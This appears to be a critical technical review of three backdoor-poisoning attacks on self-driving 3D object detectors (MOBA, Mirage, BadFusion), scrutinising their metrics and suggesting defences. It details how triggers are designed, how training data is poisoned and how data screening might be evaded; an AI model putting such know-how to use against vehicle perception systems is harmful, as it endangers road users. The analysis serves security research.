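The paper defines the ASR for resizing as "the proportion by which the bounding box sizes are reduced". Taken literally, an ASR of 94% could mean that each side of the box shrank by 94%, leaving a 4 m car with a box 24 cm long. The same passage also defines the ASR as the percentage of poisoned samples in which the backdoor activates. This definition fits the numbers better, but the paper doesn't say how much a box has to shrink for the backdoor to count as activated.

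This threshold could change the result completely. If any reduction in box size counts, an unpoisoned detector might score around 50%, because it makes some boxes slightly too small and others slightly too large. The adapted rivals scored 34% to 50% and the paper signs 46% to 51%, close to that level, so these rates could reflect weak backdoors or ordinary errors in box size. Testing an unpoisoned detector on the same recordings would show which, but the researchers report no such test.

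Chaturvedi and colleagues also report mAP on the triggered recordings. It fell to between 1% and 9% for MOBA, but was between 71% and 87% for the adapted rivals with a plate of the same design on the car. The plate alone evidently doesn't stop a detector from finding the car, so MOBA's much lower scores are good evidence that the backdoor works.

However, a low mAP doesn't mean that the error is large. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.7 for cars, a box with the right centre that is 12% too small in each dimension has an IoU of 0.88³, or 0.68, and counts as a miss. For road safety, the apparent position of the car's rear matters more. If the box for a 4 m car shrinks to 2 m around its centre, the rear seems 1 m farther away than it is. A following vehicle might brake slightly late, but it would still detect the car.

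The two measures also conflict. Without simulated intensity, PointPillars had an mAP of 0.2%, meaning almost none of its boxes were right, yet the ASR was only 53%. The backdoor may have caused other errors, such as misplaced boxes, that the ASR doesn't count.

The disappearance attack is the more dangerous of the two, and its ASR is more clearly defined, as the share of boxes that vanish. On VoxelNet its ASR was 95.33%, compared with 93.87% for resizing, but the paper describes disappearance as more challenging and resizing as having the higher ASR. That description fits only the fusion model, where disappearance succeeded in 58% of cases. SECOND and PointPillars have no disappearance results, so only the VoxelNet result supports the claim that MOBA can hide a car from a LiDAR detector.

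### Rivals with a borrowed trigger

MOBA's lead of more than 41 points over earlier attacks comes from an unequal comparison. To keep the triggers equally inconspicuous, Chaturvedi and colleagues refitted the earlier attacks with MOBA's flat plate. Zhang and colleagues had designed their attack for large objects on a roof. A sphere with a radius of 0.4 m has about eight times the plate's visible area and returns proportionally more points. With the plate, their attack had an ASR of 34% to 43%, which is weak evidence of how well the original works. The original reached 92% in simulation, but that figure counts a different error because the attack was designed to make cars disappear.

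The comparison shows only that, for a small flat trigger, MOBA's way of simulating it works better than the two older methods as the researchers implemented them. The text also summarizes these results incorrectly. It gives the older methods' averages as 49.72% and 43.28%, which are their results on VoxelNet alone, and assigns them to the wrong attacks. From the table, the averages are about 45% for BadLiDet and 39% for the attack by Zhang and colleagues.

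### How many cases the rates cover

The appendix breaks down the ASR by viewing angle, giving 91.67% from the left, 88.88% from straight behind and 96.42% from the right. These rates match 11 out of 12, 8 out of 9 and 27 out of 28 to within 0.01 points. Together they make 46 out of 49, which matches the overall result of 93.87% for VoxelNet. Many of the other rates are also multiples of 1/49, including 79.59% (39/49) and 57.14% (28/49).

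The researchers recorded about 500 samples but don't give the number of cases behind each rate. If it was 49, the VoxelNet result would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 98%, assuming independent cases. Repeated scans of the same parked car from similar positions wouldn't be independent, so the interval would be wider if they were included. The gap between MOBA's intensity formula and random values would be only two cases, 47 successes against 45. The larger differences, such as those between MOBA and its adapted rivals, would still be too large for chance to explain.

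The view from straight behind matters most for a following vehicle, and it has the lowest success rate. But that rate is based on perhaps nine cases, so one more success or failure would change it by 11 percentage points.

The results by distance are harder to accept because the appendix labels its three ranges only as close, medium and far, without giving distances in metres.

| Version | Close | Medium | Far |
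|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Without simulated intensity | 89% | 50% | 89% |
| Without distance scaling | 69% | 30% | 69% |

Every version has the same rate at close and far range, and a lower one in between. A trigger that loses points with distance should do worst when it is far away. The last row also conflicts with the main results. An overall rate can't be higher than the best rate in any of its groups, so without distance scaling it should be at most 69%, but the main results put it at 80% to 86% for the three LiDAR detectors. Unless the distance test used different recordings, at least one set of figures is wrong. The evidence therefore doesn't establish how far away the trigger works, and limited range was the main problem a reflective trigger was meant to solve.

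On VoxelNet, the ASR rose with the poisoning rate, as is usual. It was 70% with 5% of the training data poisoned, 90% with 10% and 94% with 15%. Even the lowest rate requires altering about 186 KITTI frames and their annotations, which fits the researchers' assumption that the attacker publishes a whole dataset.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also state that the poisoned detectors kept a clean mAP of about 90%. They don't report mAP for each model or for an unpoisoned detector, so readers can't tell how much the poisoning reduced accuracy.

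### Signs in the training data

MOBA's altered annotations would be easier to find than its trigger. Cars vary little in size, so a simple script can list every box that is unusually short, narrow or large for its class. A shrunken box also leaves part of the car outside it. For the disappearance version, a reviewer has to look for car-shaped clusters of points without a box, as with the 2022 attack.

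The simulated points may leave a trace too. Points from a real surface vary slightly in intensity, even when they are close together. A flat patch of points with identical intensity, repeated on the rear windows of unrelated cars, would be a strong sign of editing. An attacker could hide it by adding random variation, which the MVX-Net results suggest would weaken the attack only slightly.

Anyone testing a finished detector could record the same car with and without flat, bright objects on its windows, at measured distances. They should also run an unpoisoned detector on the same scans, as a control. The useful measurements are how far the rear of the predicted box moves, in metres, and how often the detector misses the car.

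## Mirage: a LiDAR backdoor that leaves annotations unchanged

Chaturvedi and colleagues alter the annotations in MOBA's poisoned scans, so a reviewer can look for these scans by searching for missing or misshapen boxes. In *Mirage* (June 2026), Parsons and Li leave every annotation correct and add a ball of points to a few cars in the training data. The detector can then learn that the ball is a sign of a car. If a pedestrian or cyclist later carries the same ball, the detector should miss the person and report a car.

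Parsons and Li assume an outside attacker who only places an object on or near cars that a company's recording vehicle will pass. The company's annotators then label those cars correctly, which completes the poisoning. The attacker needs no access to the dataset, the labels or the model.

### An earlier clean-label attack on LiDAR

Clean-label poisoning had already worked on camera detectors. It had also worked on a LiDAR detector, in the fake-vehicle version of the 2022 roof-object attack by Zhang and colleagues. Parsons and Li class the 2022 study as dirty-label, but only the first version of the attack is dirty-label.

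With 14% of the training scans poisoned, the clean-label version hid 75% of cars in simulation, compared with 92% when the attacker deleted boxes. When Zhang and colleagues asked 50 people recruited online to mark the vehicles in 50 scans containing 213 fake cars, only 13.5% of the responses picked out the fakes. Professional annotators might do better.

The researchers also drove a LiDAR from 30 m to 5 m away from a parked car with a cargo bag on its roof. The clean-label backdoor made the detector miss the car in 94% of 187 scans, many of them nearly identical. Parsons and Li poisoned a much smaller share of the data and aimed for a different error, but they have no physical result to compare with this one.

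### How a surrogate shapes the trigger

The attacker in *Mirage* can't see the victim's detector, so they tune the trigger on a surrogate detector, 3DSSD, which works directly on the points. Grid-based detectors are awkward to use because a point that moves slightly may jump from one cell to the next, which changes the output abruptly. Without a grid, the attacker can calculate how a small movement of each point would change the surrogate's confidence score for a car. The attacker starts with a random ball of points and makes many small adjustments to their positions, keeping their intensities fixed, to produce a pattern that the surrogate detects as a car.

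A trigger made this way can work on another architecture because detectors that learn from similar scans tend to rely on similar evidence, such as a dense group of points standing on the road. Training on the poisoned examples should also help, since it can strengthen the link between the pattern and cars even if the victim's detector at first scores the pattern as only slightly car-like.

Without poisoning, such transfer is often weak. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, added 164 points to each KITTI scan, in positions chosen to harm 3DSSD. On these scans, 3DSSD kept 68% of its normal mAP, PointPillars 83% and SECOND 87%. When they instead moved existing points by up to 10 cm, PointPillars kept 80% and SECOND only 54%. Which detector is more vulnerable therefore depends on the kind of change, and an attack's success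 on one architecture does not reliably predict its success on another.

The test in *Mirage* also gave the attacker more knowledge than an outsider would have. Parsons and Li trained the surrogate first on nuScenes, another driving dataset, and then on cars from KITTI. They tuned the trigger on several hundred KITTI scans, including the ones they later poisoned. An outsider who leaves objects in the street would not have access to a company's private recordings.

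### Results on PointPillars and SECOND

The victim starts with a public PointPillars model and fine-tunes it on 3,260 KITTI scans. In 16 of these scans (0.5%), one car carries the ball. For the test, Parsons and Li placed the ball on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists, one per scan. They counted a misclassification if the detector missed the person and reported a car within 3 m of the ball's centre, with a confidence of at least 0.1. If the detector missed the person and no car appeared, they counted a disappearance. Total disruption is the sum of the two rates.

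As a control, they repeated the experiment with a random ball of the same size and number of points, but did not tune the points' positions. All figures are percentages, averaged over pedestrians and cyclists.

| Detector and trigger | Scans poisoned | Misclassification | Disappearance | Total disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, random ball | 0.5 | 42.0 | 58.0 | 100.0 |
| PointPillars, tuned ball | 0.5 | 73.0 | 26.0 | 99.0 |
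| SECOND, random ball | 10 | 56.5 | 27.5 | 84.0 |
| SECOND, tuned ball | 10 | 47.5 | 27.0 | 74.5 |

With the tuned ball, PointPillars misclassified 83% of cyclists and 63% of pedestrians as cars. Parsons and Li attribute the difference to pedestrians' sparser returns, which make it harder for the detector to predict a car with high confidence.

The SECOND experiment was easier for the attacker than the PointPillars one. The poisoning rate was twenty times as high, the ball was larger, and a car up to 5 m away counted as a success. A person counted as missed unless a predicted pedestrian or cyclist box overlapped the true one with an IoU of at least 0.6, rather than 0.5. Even so, the misclassification rate was 25 percentage points lower.

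Parsons and Li attribute this to how the two detectors treat height. PointPillars reduces each pillar to a single summary, in which a dense ball stands out whatever its vertical structure. SECOND keeps the ball's vertical structure, which doesn't resemble a car's. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed too many other things to confirm it.

### What tuning the trigger achieved

Tuning made PointPillars report a car in 73% of the test cases instead of 42%. It did not make the detector miss more people, because the random ball already disrupted every detection. With 200 test cases for each trigger, the 31-point difference is too large to be due to chance in which people the researchers tested.

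On SECOND, the random ball succeeded more often than the tuned ball (56.5% against 47.5%), though with 200 cases each the difference could be chance. When Parsons and Li counted only cars reported with a confidence of at least 0.5, the random ball's rate fell to 8.0% and the tuned ball's to 25.5%. They conclude that tuning produces more confident false cars, which these figures support. But 25.5% with a tenth of the scans poisoned is much weaker than the headline result.

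The relevant confidence threshold depends on the vehicle's software. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, say that planning systems typically accept detections with a confidence as low as 0.10 or 0.15 to avoid missing real objects. At those thresholds, tuning the ball would not have helped the attacker on SECOND.

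### Added points or a learned backdoor?

The random ball shows how much tuning contributes, but not how much poisoning does. The control followed the same procedure, so its detector also trained on correctly labelled cars with a random ball on them and may have learned a backdoor of its own. Separating the two effects would require placing each ball on people and testing a detector that had never trained on either. Parsons and Li report no such test.

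Several results suggest that the added points cause much of the disruption by themselves. Parsons and Li tested 360 combinations of poisoning rate, ball size and point density on PointPillars, with poisoning rates from 0.1% (about three scans) to 15%. Total disruption was above 80% in most combinations and varied little with the poisoning rate. A learned effect would normally grow as the detector was trained on more poisoned scans.

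The trigger is also much larger than a pedestrian. It has a radius of 1 m and stands on the ground, so it surrounds almost the whole person. It contains 1,000 points, whereas a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide returns about 350 points at 10 m and 90 at 20 m with the example scanner used earlier for the spheres and the flat plate. The detector therefore has to find the person in a cloud made up mostly of trigger points.

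PointPillars may be especially sensitive to extra points. Zhang, Hou and Yuan explain that it describes each point partly by its distance from the average position of all points in the same pillar. Extra points shift that average, which changes how the real points are described. Chandorkar and colleagues add that pedestrians and cyclists occupy few pillars, which makes their representations easy to disturb.

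Experiments on unpoisoned detectors partly support this concern. When Chandorkar and colleagues added points to nuScenes scans, the average precision of PointPillars fell by 37% for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists and by 85% for cars, relative to its normal value. But they chose those points to harm that detector, so a random ball with the same number of points might do less damage.

One experiment in *Mirage* suggests otherwise. With 2% of the scans poisoned, Parsons and Li compared the ball with a box that had the same number of points and roughly the proportions of a car. The ball disrupted 97% of detections and the box only 44%, so adding 1,000 points near a person is not always enough to hide them. But the box spreads its points over a larger volume, so the result is still consistent with a dense cluster of points obscuring the person.

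The poisoning probably matters more for misclassification, because the misclassification rate rose with the share of poisoned scans. With the 1 m ball at its highest density, the rate was 73% when 0.5% of scans were poisoned and 83% when 5% were. But the attacker tuned the ball until an unpoisoned surrogate model classified it as a car, and an unpoisoned PointPillars might sometimes do the same. Without a baseline from an unpoisoned PointPillars, we can't tell how much of the 73% is due to the backdoor.

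If the poisoned scans cause the errors, the developer needs to find those scans. But if the ball also hides people from a clean detector, an attacker doesn't need to poison anything, and inspecting the dataset won't help.

A fair test would also account for people whom the detector misses even without a trigger. Chandorkar and colleagues exclude such objects, arguing that they inflate success rates, but the definitions in *Mirage* do not exclude them. Chandorkar and colleagues also count a correct detection as a detector failure if its confidence drops below 0.15. In their tests on Waymo, a third driving dataset, the two changes together moved the success rates by no more than two points, but one change lowers the rate and the other raises it, so they may partly cancel out.

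### Clean accuracy and a single training run

The poisoned PointPillars had a clean mAP of 57.5%, which was 6.1 points below the public model it started from. Parsons and Li attribute the drop to fine-tuning rather than the poison, since the detector in the random-ball experiment lost even more, 7.7 points. That comparison is weak because both detectors trained on poisoned scans. Their larger set of experiments is better evidence, because clean mAP fell by roughly 5 to 9 points at every setting, even with only about three poisoned scans, which are unlikely to do that much harm.

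Fine-tuning on the same scans without balls would have settled the question and provided the missing unpoisoned baseline. In any case, a developer who fine-tuned a public model and lost six points would probably look for the cause before putting the model in a vehicle. The loss may also have made the attack look stronger. The mean covers three classes, so if most of the loss was in the pedestrian or cyclist class, the detector was already missing more of those objects before anyone added a trigger.

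Parsons and Li trained each model once, with a single random seed. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the scans, so a second run could give a different rate. Their own results suggest how large the difference could be. In the comparison with the box, the ball reached a misclassification rate of 61% with 2% of the scans poisoned. That is 12 points below the headline rate of 73%, even though the attacker had poisoned four times as many scans. The two runs may have differed in some way the paper doesn't describe, but the gap is a reason to treat 73% as approximate.

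The headline result is also one of the better ones among the 360 settings. At the highest point density, the median misclassification rate was 33%. The rate stayed low for balls with a radius of up to 0.9 m, jumped at 1.0 m and then declined gradually. Parsons and Li don't explain why the extra 10 cm makes such a difference. If they tuned one ball for each radius, the 1 m ball may have turned out unusually well by chance. Tuning several balls of each size would test this.

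### A two-metre ball that exists only in simulation

Parsons and Li inserted every trigger digitally and leave a physical test to future work. They argue that available materials could reproduce the points, and that a pedestrian could wear the device as a backpack or a cyclist could fix it to a rear rack. However, the device they illustrate, which is meant to make people disappear, has a radius of 0.2 m and 30 reflecting elements. The trigger that produced the main result is five times as wide and would not fit on a person's back. At a radius of 0.2 m, the misclassification rate was low.

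The digital ball also differs from what a LiDAR would record. Its points fill the whole volume, while a scanner mostly records the first surface that each beam meets. When the ball is added to a car, the method appears to centre it on the vehicle, where the bodywork would hide much of a real object. The digital ball has 1,000 points at any distance, whereas a solid ball of that size would return about 1,300 points at 10 m but only 80 at 40 m with the same example scanner.

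The poisoning rate may be harder to reach in a larger dataset, because an attacker would need to poison more than 16 scans. If a company had collected one million scans, half a percent would be 5,000. A device beside a busy road would appear in many consecutive scans, but these would be nearly identical, so the detector would probably learn less from them than from the same number of different scenes.

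### Defences the authors argue about

Parsons and Li tested no defences, but they argue that existing ones would struggle, starting with methods that screen the training data for unusual internal features. Most of these methods are designed for inputs with one label and one set of features. A street scan contains many objects, which would dilute the ball's influence, and there is no false label to reveal the attack. This argument applies less to a defender who examines each annotated car's features separately, which would remove most of the dilution.

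They also consider searching for compact groups of very bright points, which a physical trigger would produce, but object that reflective traffic signs produce them too. Searching by shape might work better. A ball 2 m high rises above the roof of an ordinary car, so a script could list cars with dense points just outside their boxes. A script could also find the digital version, because it consists of groups of four points only millimetres apart, while neighbouring beams of the example scanner are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m.

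Parsons and Li discuss cleaning each scan before it reaches a deployed detector. Removing isolated points or thinning the scan would also remove some of the few points on distant pedestrians. An attacker could also adapt the ball, since Xiang and colleagues found that carefully arranging a trigger's points helps it evade anomaly detectors.

*Mirage* cites the study by Zhang, Hou and Yuan as evidence that rotating the scan is the best simple transformation on average. That ranking comes from attacks that move existing points. Attacks that add points are more similar to the ball, and for those Zhang, Hou and Yuan found that rescaling the scan worked best, though the share of mAP the detectors kept rose only from 82% to 88%. None of their experiments involved a backdoor. Rotation also seems unlikely to help much here because a ball looks similar from every side.

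Another candidate is *CloudFort* (Lan, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a defence for classifiers. It divides an object's point cloud into eight regions, removes one region at a time and compares the classifier's predictions. If the trigger sits in one region, at least one version of the object is free of it. Lan and colleagues tested the method against Xiang and colleagues' classifier backdoor, which uses a small cluster as its trigger. Parsons and Li object that a detector doesn't make a single prediction per scan. A defender could crop the scan around each detection, but removing one of the eight regions would still leave most of a ball-shaped trigger that surrounds a pedestrian.

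Zhang and colleagues did test a defence against the dirty-label version of their own roof-object attack. They added as many training scans as there were poisoned ones, with various objects on the roofs of correctly labelled cars. The attack success rate fell from 94% to 77%, and to 72% when all the added objects had the same general shape as the trigger. For *Mirage*, the equivalent would be adding random balls of points to correctly labelled pedestrians and cyclists. If the 2022 result carries over, this should weaken the backdoor somewhat, and it would also train the detector to find people among unexpected points.

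## BadFusion: a camera trigger against camera-LiDAR fusion

The triggers in *Mirage* and in the 2022 roof-object attack were large because a LiDAR records few points from a small object. A camera records far more detail, so in *BadFusion* Chaturvedi and colleagues put the trigger in the camera image and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Their trigger is a 15-by-15-pixel patch on a car, and the target model combines data from both sensors to predict 3D boxes. Several attacks designed for camera detectors failed on these models, which the researchers attribute to how the models match camera pixels with LiDAR points.

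### From LiDAR points to pixels

All three models in the study start from the LiDAR data and add information from the camera, in four steps:

1. The model projects each LiDAR point into the image to find where the camera sees the same spot. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, write this step for KITTI as y = PRTx. Here x is the 3D point, T converts it from the LiDAR's coordinates to the camera's, R corrects the camera's alignment, and P turns the result into a pixel position y.
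2. An image network turns the picture into a map of features, which are numbers that describe the colours, edges and shapes around each position.
3. The model looks up the features at each projected position and attaches them to the LiDAR data there.
4. The rest of the network predicts 3D boxes from the combined data.

The models differ in the third step. *MVX-Net* (Sindagi, Zhou and Tuzel, 2019) describes each LiDAR point with seven numbers, such as its position and reflectance, and appends 16 more from the image. Focals Conv-F, from *Focal Sparse Convolutional Networks for 3D Object Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022), first groups the points into small blocks (voxels). It reads the image at a quarter of its original resolution and adds the image features to the blocks. At the output, it adds them only to blocks it scores as important, usually because they lie on an object. *EPNet*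 (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) looks up image features at several scales and blends the nearest ones when a point falls between two positions. It also learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each point's image features, so it can ignore them where glare or an obstacle makes them unreliable.

All three models look up image features only at pixels where LiDAR points land, so only a few lookups fall inside the trigger patch. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this trigger sparsity.

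### How much of the patch the LiDAR points sample

Geiger and colleagues publish the resolutions of KITTI's sensors, which allow a rough estimate. The figures in this table are arithmetic, not measurements.

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 1,392 pixels over 90°, or 15.5 per degree | 512 pixels over 35°, or 14.6 per degree |
| Angle covered by 15 pixels | 0.97° | 1.03° |
| Spacing of LiDAR points | 0.09° | 26.8° over 64 beams, or 0.42° |
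| LiDAR points across the patch | 10.8 | 2.4 |

Multiplying the last two figures gives about 26 points, so roughly 12% of the patch's 225 pixels receive one.

The horizontal spacing of 0.09° may be too fine. Geiger and colleagues also report 1.3 million points per second at ten rotations per second. That is about 2,000 points per beam in each rotation, or one every 0.18°, which would halve the estimate to 13. The 0.09° figure may come from a slower rotation, since the density of points depends on the rotation rate the user chooses, according to *Real-Time 3D Lidar*, Velodyne's data sheet for a version of this scanner. On the other hand, an ordinary lens has fewer pixels per degree at the centre of the image than at the edges, so a patch near the centre covers a wider angle and could receive about 50% more points.

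The researchers' own counts are similar. They usually found 25 to 35 points, with a range of 0 to 60, on patches placed where each car had the most points.

However, the remaining pixels have some influence, because each image feature summarises an area. The original MVX-Net takes its features from a late layer of the image network VGG16, which has one position for every 16 by 16 pixels, an area larger than the whole patch. Chaturvedi and colleagues used a different image network, but it also combines neighbouring pixels. Sparsity therefore mainly limits how many LiDAR points receive features affected by the trigger. On the back of a car 20 m away, the patch covers about 5% of the visible area, so about one in twenty of the car's points would receive features from inside it. The positions of all the points still match a car of normal size.

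### Different pixels in each frame

The second obstacle is that the sampled pixels change from frame to frame. By the same arithmetic, rows of LiDAR points are about six pixels apart in the image, so a patch 15 pixels high contains either two or three of them. If the car moves slightly, the model samples different pixel rows of the trigger, and the number of points inside it can change by half.

This matters most for a trigger with many colours. If two frames each sampled 26 of the 225 pixels at random, they would have only about three in common (26 × 26/225). Real points lie in rows, so the overlap would be less even, but the model would still train on one set of colours and receive another on the road. Chaturvedi and colleagues call this trigger inconsistency. The image network also reduces this inconsistency, because neighbouring positions share much of the same information.

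### A plain patch where points are dense

BadFusion uses a single-colour patch, so it doesn't matter which of its pixels the LiDAR points sample. The attacker places the patch where the car has many LiDAR points, so that more of them carry the trigger. On the road, the attacker doesn't have the victim's LiDAR scan and has to estimate the dense area from a camera image. In the tests, having the scan raised the ASR by only 1 to 2 percentage points.

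The evidence that a plain colour helps is fairly good. When the researchers added a few pixels of other colours, as in an emoji sticker, the ASR on MVX-Net fell from 95% to 80%. They didn't test a plain patch at a random place on the car, so it is less clear how much dense placement contributes. In their examples, the estimated position often missed the densest area and the attack still worked, which suggests that exact placement isn't critical once the model has learned the backdoor.

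The ASR also varied with the patch size and with which cars were poisoned. With a training patch of 20 by 20 pixels, it fell to 62%. The researchers attribute the drop to the number of LiDAR points varying more in a larger patch, usually from 38 to 55. But the relative variation hardly changed, at about 18% either side of the middle value compared with 17% for the smaller patch. The researchers also chose the poisoned cars so that the number of points in the patch followed a bell curve. Two less balanced selections lowered the ASR to 87% and 61%, and the second also cut clean mAP to 40%. They report no repeated training runs, so chance may explain part of these differences. If the differences are real, an attacker who can't choose which cars to poison would probably do worse than the headline figures.

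### Results on three models

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained the models on KITTI's 3,712 training frames and poisoned 15% of the data. They don't say what the 15% is a percentage of, but it is probably labelled objects, which would mean about 2,400 poisoned objects. In the appendix, raising the rate by 5 percentage points adds 800 samples, whereas 5% of the frames would be only 186.

This is a dirty-label attack. The attacker shrinks the 3D box of each poisoned car by 75% for the resizing goal, or moves the box to another position for the disappearance goal. The car's LiDAR points remain normal, so the patch in the image is the only consistent clue to the false label.

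For comparison, the researchers adapted three older attacks to the resizing goal, with the same patch size and poisoning rate. OptimizedTrigger (2018) comes from image classification, while *BadDet* and UntarOD (2023) target camera detectors. Each cell gives the ASR for resizing, followed in brackets by mAP on clean and then triggered images, all in percent.

| Attack | MVX-Net | Focals Conv-F | EPNet |
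|---|---|---|---|
| None | – (93.8, –) | – (94.8, –) | – (94.4, –) |
| OptimizedTrigger | 49.49 (18.9, 21.1) | 5.45 (94.7, 95.0) | 95.45 (95.4, 6.9) |
| *BadDet* | 39.32 (36.1, 48.2) | 6.91 (96.4, 94.6) | 5.93 (94.5, 93.8) |
| UntarOD | 46.74 (65.0, 37.6) | 7.89 (93.8, 93.2) | 92.03 (95.3, 12.9) |
| BadFusion | 95.28 (88.7, 3.1) | 90.54 (95.1, 28.0) | 92.44 (95.7, 8.3) |
| BadFusion with the LiDAR scan | 96.74 (88.7, 1.6) | 91.72 (95.1, 23.1) | 94.30 (95.7, 6.5) |

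The paper's text gives 94.30% as BadFusion's result on EPNet, but its table lists that figure for the version with access to the LiDAR scan. The comparable result is 92.44%. The conference version by Chaturvedi and colleagues contains the same mismatch.

BadFusion was the only one of the four attacks that worked on all three models. It lowered MVX-Net's clean mAP by five points, which a careful buyer might notice, but didn't lower the clean scores of the other two. The test used only cars that KITTI rates as easy to detect, so the results provide little evidence about distant or partly hidden vehicles.

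### Protection that depended on the architecture

On Focals Conv-F, the older attacks had an ASR of 5% to 8%, and the trigger changed mAP by less than two points. This supports the researchers' claim that fusion can block a camera trigger. On EPNet, however, OptimizedTrigger and UntarOD both exceeded 92% ASR, and OptimizedTrigger did slightly better than BadFusion. A developer therefore can't assume that a model resists camera triggers just because it also uses LiDAR.

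Chaturvedi and colleagues blame EPNet's interpolation, which lets image features next to a projected point contribute to that point, but this can't be the whole explanation. Interpolation blends only the nearest positions in the feature map, and MVX-Net's features already summarise a wider area. *SDVRF* (2023), a paper on another fusion method, groups EPNet with MVX-Net and describes the match between points and pixels as sparse in both. Interpolation also doesn't explain why the *BadDet* attack reached only 6% on EPNet.

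Other parts of EPNet may matter more. It reads the image at several scales, which gives the trigger several routes into the model. Huang and colleagues designed the learned weight to suppress misleading image features, but training on poisoned labels could teach the model to raise that weight when the trigger is present. Chaturvedi and colleagues didn't disable these components one at a time, so their experiment can't show which made the difference.

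The older attacks had higher ASRs on MVX-Net, from 39% to 49%, but they also lowered its clean mAP from 94% to between 19% and 65%. Chaturvedi and colleagues explain that these poisoned models predicted smaller boxes whether or not the trigger was present. The ASR therefore includes cars whose boxes would have shrunk without it. With OptimizedTrigger and *BadDet*, mAP was higher on triggered images than on clean ones, so the patch probably caused few of the errors. UntarOD may have implanted a partial backdoor, since the trigger lowered mAP from 65% to 38%, but no buyer would accept a model with such a low clean score.

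False labels on 15% of the data did a surprising amount of damage, possibly because the attacker poisoned only cars that KITTI rates as easy or medium, and the test used easy ones. More than 15% of the training cars that resembled the test cars may therefore have had false labels. The researchers don't explain why the same poisoning rate left Focals Conv-F's accuracy intact.

### What counts as a smaller box

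The ASR for resizing has the same weakness as in *MOBA*. Chaturvedi and colleagues give no minimum decrease in box size, so a harmless patch could reach an ASR close to 50%. They also report no ASR for an unpoisoned model.

The results on Focals Conv-F suggest that a box had to shrink by some minimum amount to count towards ASR, because the older attacks would otherwise have scored far more than 5% to 8%. But the minimum can't have been large. BadFusion's ASR of 90.5% on this model leaves 9.5% of boxes at their normal size, while mAP on triggered images was 28%. Average precision can't be much higher than the share of real cars that the model finds with an accurate box. If both figures describe the same cars, almost a fifth of the cars must have had boxes that counted as both smaller and correct. That is possible if those boxes shrank only slightly, because a box that is a tenth too small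 in each dimension can still count as correct.

The very low mAP on MVX-Net and EPNet is better evidence that BadFusion works. A patch of the same size barely affected Focals Conv-F under the older attacks or EPNet under *BadDet*, so the patch alone doesn't seem to stop either model from detecting a car. The researchers don't report how far the predicted rear of the car moved.

The disappearance results, which cover only MVX-Net, have a different problem, because the ASR and mAP conflict. In the version that moves the boxes closer, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels at test time supposedly made 96% of cars disappear, yet mAP was 44.5%. If the model had missed 96% of the cars, mAP could hardly have exceeded 4%. With the largest patch, mAP fell to 0.8%, but the ASR also fell, to 91%. The two scores must count different cars or use different rules for a missed one. The low mAP with larger patches shows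 that the model rarely drew a correct box, but it might have drawn a wrong one instead of none. The difference matters because a vehicle might brake for a car with a misplaced box but drive into one with no box.

### No test with a real sticker

Chaturvedi and colleagues say that an attacker could put the trigger on a car as a sticker, but they tested only patches inserted into KITTI images and never photographed a real sticker. When they introduced *MOBA* the following year, they named the lack of physical realizability as a key limitation of existing backdoor attacks.

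The inserted patch had the same size in pixels on every car, while a real sticker looks smaller as the distance grows. By the camera figures above, 15 pixels correspond to about 17 cm on a car 10 m away and 70 cm at 40 m. A sticker 35 cm wide would span 30 pixels at 10 m, 15 at 20 m and 10 at 30 m. When the researchers varied the patch's size at test time, the resizing ASR on MVX-Net rose from 90% at 10 pixels to 97% at 30, so the change in size alone may not defeat the attack over that range. They didn't test how shade or low sun would change the colour, which matters because the trigger is only a colour.

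A real sticker could also change the intensity of the LiDAR points it covers, so the model would receive data that was absent from its training set. Calibration can also introduce error. Geiger and colleagues recalibrated KITTI's sensors after each day of recording to avoid drift. On a less carefully maintained vehicle, an error of half a degree between camera and LiDAR would shift every lookup by about seven pixels, nearly half the width of the patch. Some points on the sticker would then receive features from the bodywork beside it.

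Chaturvedi and colleagues describe two other ways the attack can fail. Some cars return too few LiDAR points even in their densest area. Where two cars overlap in the image, the trigger can shrink or remove the box of the wrong one.

### Simple defences and visible labels

The researchers tested three general defences on MVX-Net. Adding slight noise to the images and compressing them as JPEGs each left the ASR at about 95%, as expected, since neither does much to a patch of solid colour. The third defence trained the model with a strong penalty on large weights, to push it away from its original weights, and then fine-tuned it. The ASR was still 93%.

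The annotations are easier to check. A script that lists boxes of unusual size would find the resized cars, as with *MOBA*. For disappearance, the attacker moves the box to half or twice the car's distance. At half the distance, the box contains almost no LiDAR points because the laser beams passed through that space to reach the car, so a script that counts the points in each box would flag it. A box at twice the distance is harder to judge because the car may hide that area from the scanner, and honest annotators also label partly hidden vehicles. In both cases, though, a car clearly visible in the camera image and the LiDAR scan has no box around it.

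## Does fusing sensors raise the attacker's cost?

BadFusion changed only the camera images, and the normal LiDAR points on the same cars did not prevent the errors. But older camera triggers failed on some of the same models, which suggests that fusion can make an attack harder. How much harder depends on how the system combines its sensors and on what the attacker can change in training.

### Two views of a second sensor

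Fusing sensors may protect a model because many triggers alter the data from only one sensor. A reflective plate on a rear window changes the LiDAR points, but the camera still records a car of ordinary size. A model that gives enough weight to the image should report the car correctly. To fool such a model, the attacker would have to alter both sensors' data in a matching way.

The argument that fusion doesn't protect against backdoors starts with how objects are annotated. A jointly trained fusion model produces one set of boxes, and each object has one annotation. *MOBA* (Chaturvedi et al.) trains the fusion model by comparing its prediction f(x′, c) with y\*, where x′ is a LiDAR scan with the trigger, c is the unaltered camera image and y\* is the altered annotation. If the model uses the image to report the car correctly, training counts that as an error. Most other training images show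 similar cars with correct annotations, so the model can't just ignore the camera. It can reduce its loss on both the poisoned and the clean examples by learning to let the trigger outweigh the camera data.

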